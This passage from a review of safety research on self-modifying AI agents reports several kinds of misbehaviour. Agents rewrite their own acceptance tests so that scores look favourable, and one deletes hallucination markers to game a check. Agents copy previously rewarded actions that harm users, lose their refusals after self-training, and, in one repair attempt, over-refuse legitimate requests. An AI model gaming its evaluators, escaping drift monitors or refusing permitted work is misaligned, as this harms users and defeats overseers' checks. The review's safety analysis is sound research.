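PACE, another recent method, limits only the chance of wrongly accepting a single candidate edit. If that chance is 5% and the agent proposes 100 useless edits, it could accept about five of them.

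These guarantees also depend on how the system uses its test data. If an agent repeatedly sees detailed results from the same validation set, its later edits may overfit it. Wu and colleagues draw fresh samples after settling on each candidate. TRUST instead adds a correction, which works only if the bias from reuse is no larger than its designers assumed. According to Pu and colleagues, the REUSE method reveals only whether each edit passed. Ten such decisions can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories, few enough for designers to account for all of them.

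In every case the error rate applies to a score that people chose in advance, so an agent could pass any of these gates while becoming less safe if safety doesn't affect the score. Wu and colleagues also assume that the agent can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used.

### Safety lost during ordinary self-improvement

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in agents that changed their own memory, tools, workflow or model weights while nobody was attacking them. The paper coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways its designers didn't intend.

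The clearest result concerns memory. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. Researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those summaries in its prompt. The summaries lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so its tendency to refuse was still there, but a few pages of programming advice had made it much less effective.

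In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave leading models of the time a record of past cases and how well each had gone. More than 60% of the time, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good feedback before, even though it now harmed the user or the business. One medical agent, whose record showed success with reassurance, told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the result shows how easily a misleading memory can influence a model, but not how often agents would build up such memories on their own.

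Self-training also weakened safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after this training. When they repeated the training with two models and measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety clearly trended downward. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and avoid phishing sites. Further training by developers can cause similar forgetting, but here the agent chose much of the training material, so people had less opportunity to add safety examples.

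Agents created and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These failure rates are evidence of a hazard but not of drift, because they don't measure change from a starting level.

### Measuring drift from the starting point

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured drift against the initial model, so that many small changes could not escape notice. Their Goal Drift Index compares a new answer with the original one in four ways:

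index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.12 × change in vocabulary + 0.21 × change in format + 0.29 × change in the overall distribution of answers

Each part is meant to range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using a small set of answers that people labelled as drifting or not. The system stops if the index passes the threshold, if an answer breaks all its constraints, or if quality seems likely to fall back.

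They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 63 programming tasks, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions designed to attract false answers, for up to 20 cycles each.

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

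The gain in quality divided by the drift is about 0.38 for programming, 0.35 for mathematics and 0.07 for truthfulness. Truthfulness improved least for a similar amount of drift, and more than half of its violations were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues define efficiency as the same ratio but report values of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.60, which are hard to reconcile with these averages.

The researchers never ran the same loop without the safeguards, so they couldn't measure how much the safeguards helped or what drawbacks they had. They expect that an unguarded system would have drifted more. They also report in one passage that 27.5% of tasks settled down within the limit, but in another that 91.5% did. Both passages give the count as 173 of 189, which matches the higher figure.

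This was also probably not self-modification. In each cycle, the system scored an answer and wrote a prompt asking for a better one. Neither the model's weights nor its code changed, although Sahoo and colleagues call the result an improved model. The scoring also used a reference solution, which an agent working on a new problem wouldn't have.

The index measures differences in text, which are a poor guide to changes in goals. An answer with the same meaning but completely new wording and layout could score 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.33, slightly more than the average for programming. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer might hardly affect the score. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the index would also miss a problem already present in the initial model, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

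### When the test changes along with the agent

Comparing an agent with its starting point requires a measure that keeps the same meaning as the agent changes. Pu and colleagues collect several cases in which the measure's meaning changed. In one study, agents rewrote both their own policies and the tests used to accept them. Results on the internal tests could stay favourable while performance on a sealed outside test got worse. In another, a set of skills and the program that judged them evolved together. When the researchers removed the judge's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything. Systems that invent their own problems can fail in a similar way, as the part that writes the problems and the part that solves them increasingly agree on wrong answers.

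Rescoring old versions on the new test helps show whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier test. Suppose the first version scored 60 on the old test and the latest scores 75 on the new one. If the first version scores 74 on the new test, almost all of the apparent progress came from the change of test. Rescoring makes the two versions comparable, but it doesn't show that either test measures the right thing.

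Even a fixed test may miss most changes. Pu and colleagues cite a study of mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, in which the tests supplied with its code rejected only 25.3% of revisions that altered its behaviour. A method that searched for better tests raised this to 59.9% and wrongly rejected 4% of revisions that left behaviour unchanged.

### How long the tested sequences are

Most experiments on self-editing agents have been short. Among those that Pu and colleagues compare, a coding agent called SICA made 15 edits to itself, and MASS, which changes both its workflow and its weights, went through two cycles. Another study followed agents for 20 or 40 rounds as they passed on tools and notes, and Hyperagents ran for 100 search steps. These units aren't equivalent, because a search can branch, so 100 steps don't necessarily produce an agent that has been modified 100 times. The Darwin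 Gödel Machine's marker-deleting agent came from a run of 150 rounds but was only two modifications away from the original.

Sequences of this length can't rule out small risks that matter over a long series of changes. If each edit had an independent 0.1% chance of destroying some safety property, 80 successive edits would have only about an 8% chance of including a failure. Even 100 edits without a failure would be consistent with a risk of nearly 3% per edit.

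There is even less evidence about changes to the procedure that makes improvements. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve that procedure. Only four of the 26 compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

### Whether agents can repair what they lose

The same methods can also target safety. In an early example, the Darwin Gödel Machine worked out for itself how to detect many of its imaginary tool calls and remove them from its output. Pu and colleagues describe more direct attempts, such as SIGMA, in which a model wrote its own training tasks and marking criteria from a written specification of good behaviour, then judged its own answers. One round improved its results on safety tests without reducing its general abilities.

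A repair can also make an agent too cautious. When researchers gave a web-browsing agent memories of refusing dangerous requests, it took fewer unsafe actions but also turned down more legitimate requests. ReSI, a method for repeated safety training, is meant to prevent this by setting minimum scores for helpfulness and following instructions. Among the candidates that meet these minimums, it chooses the one with the largest safety gain. It sets the minimums relative to the initial model rather than the previous round, which prevents small losses from adding up, at least on the abilities it measures. In tests on four models, each went through one to three accepted rounds.

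A repair to a self-editing agent also has to survive the agent's later edits. Pu and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs do, because few studies have tested agents that keep editing themselves after a repair.
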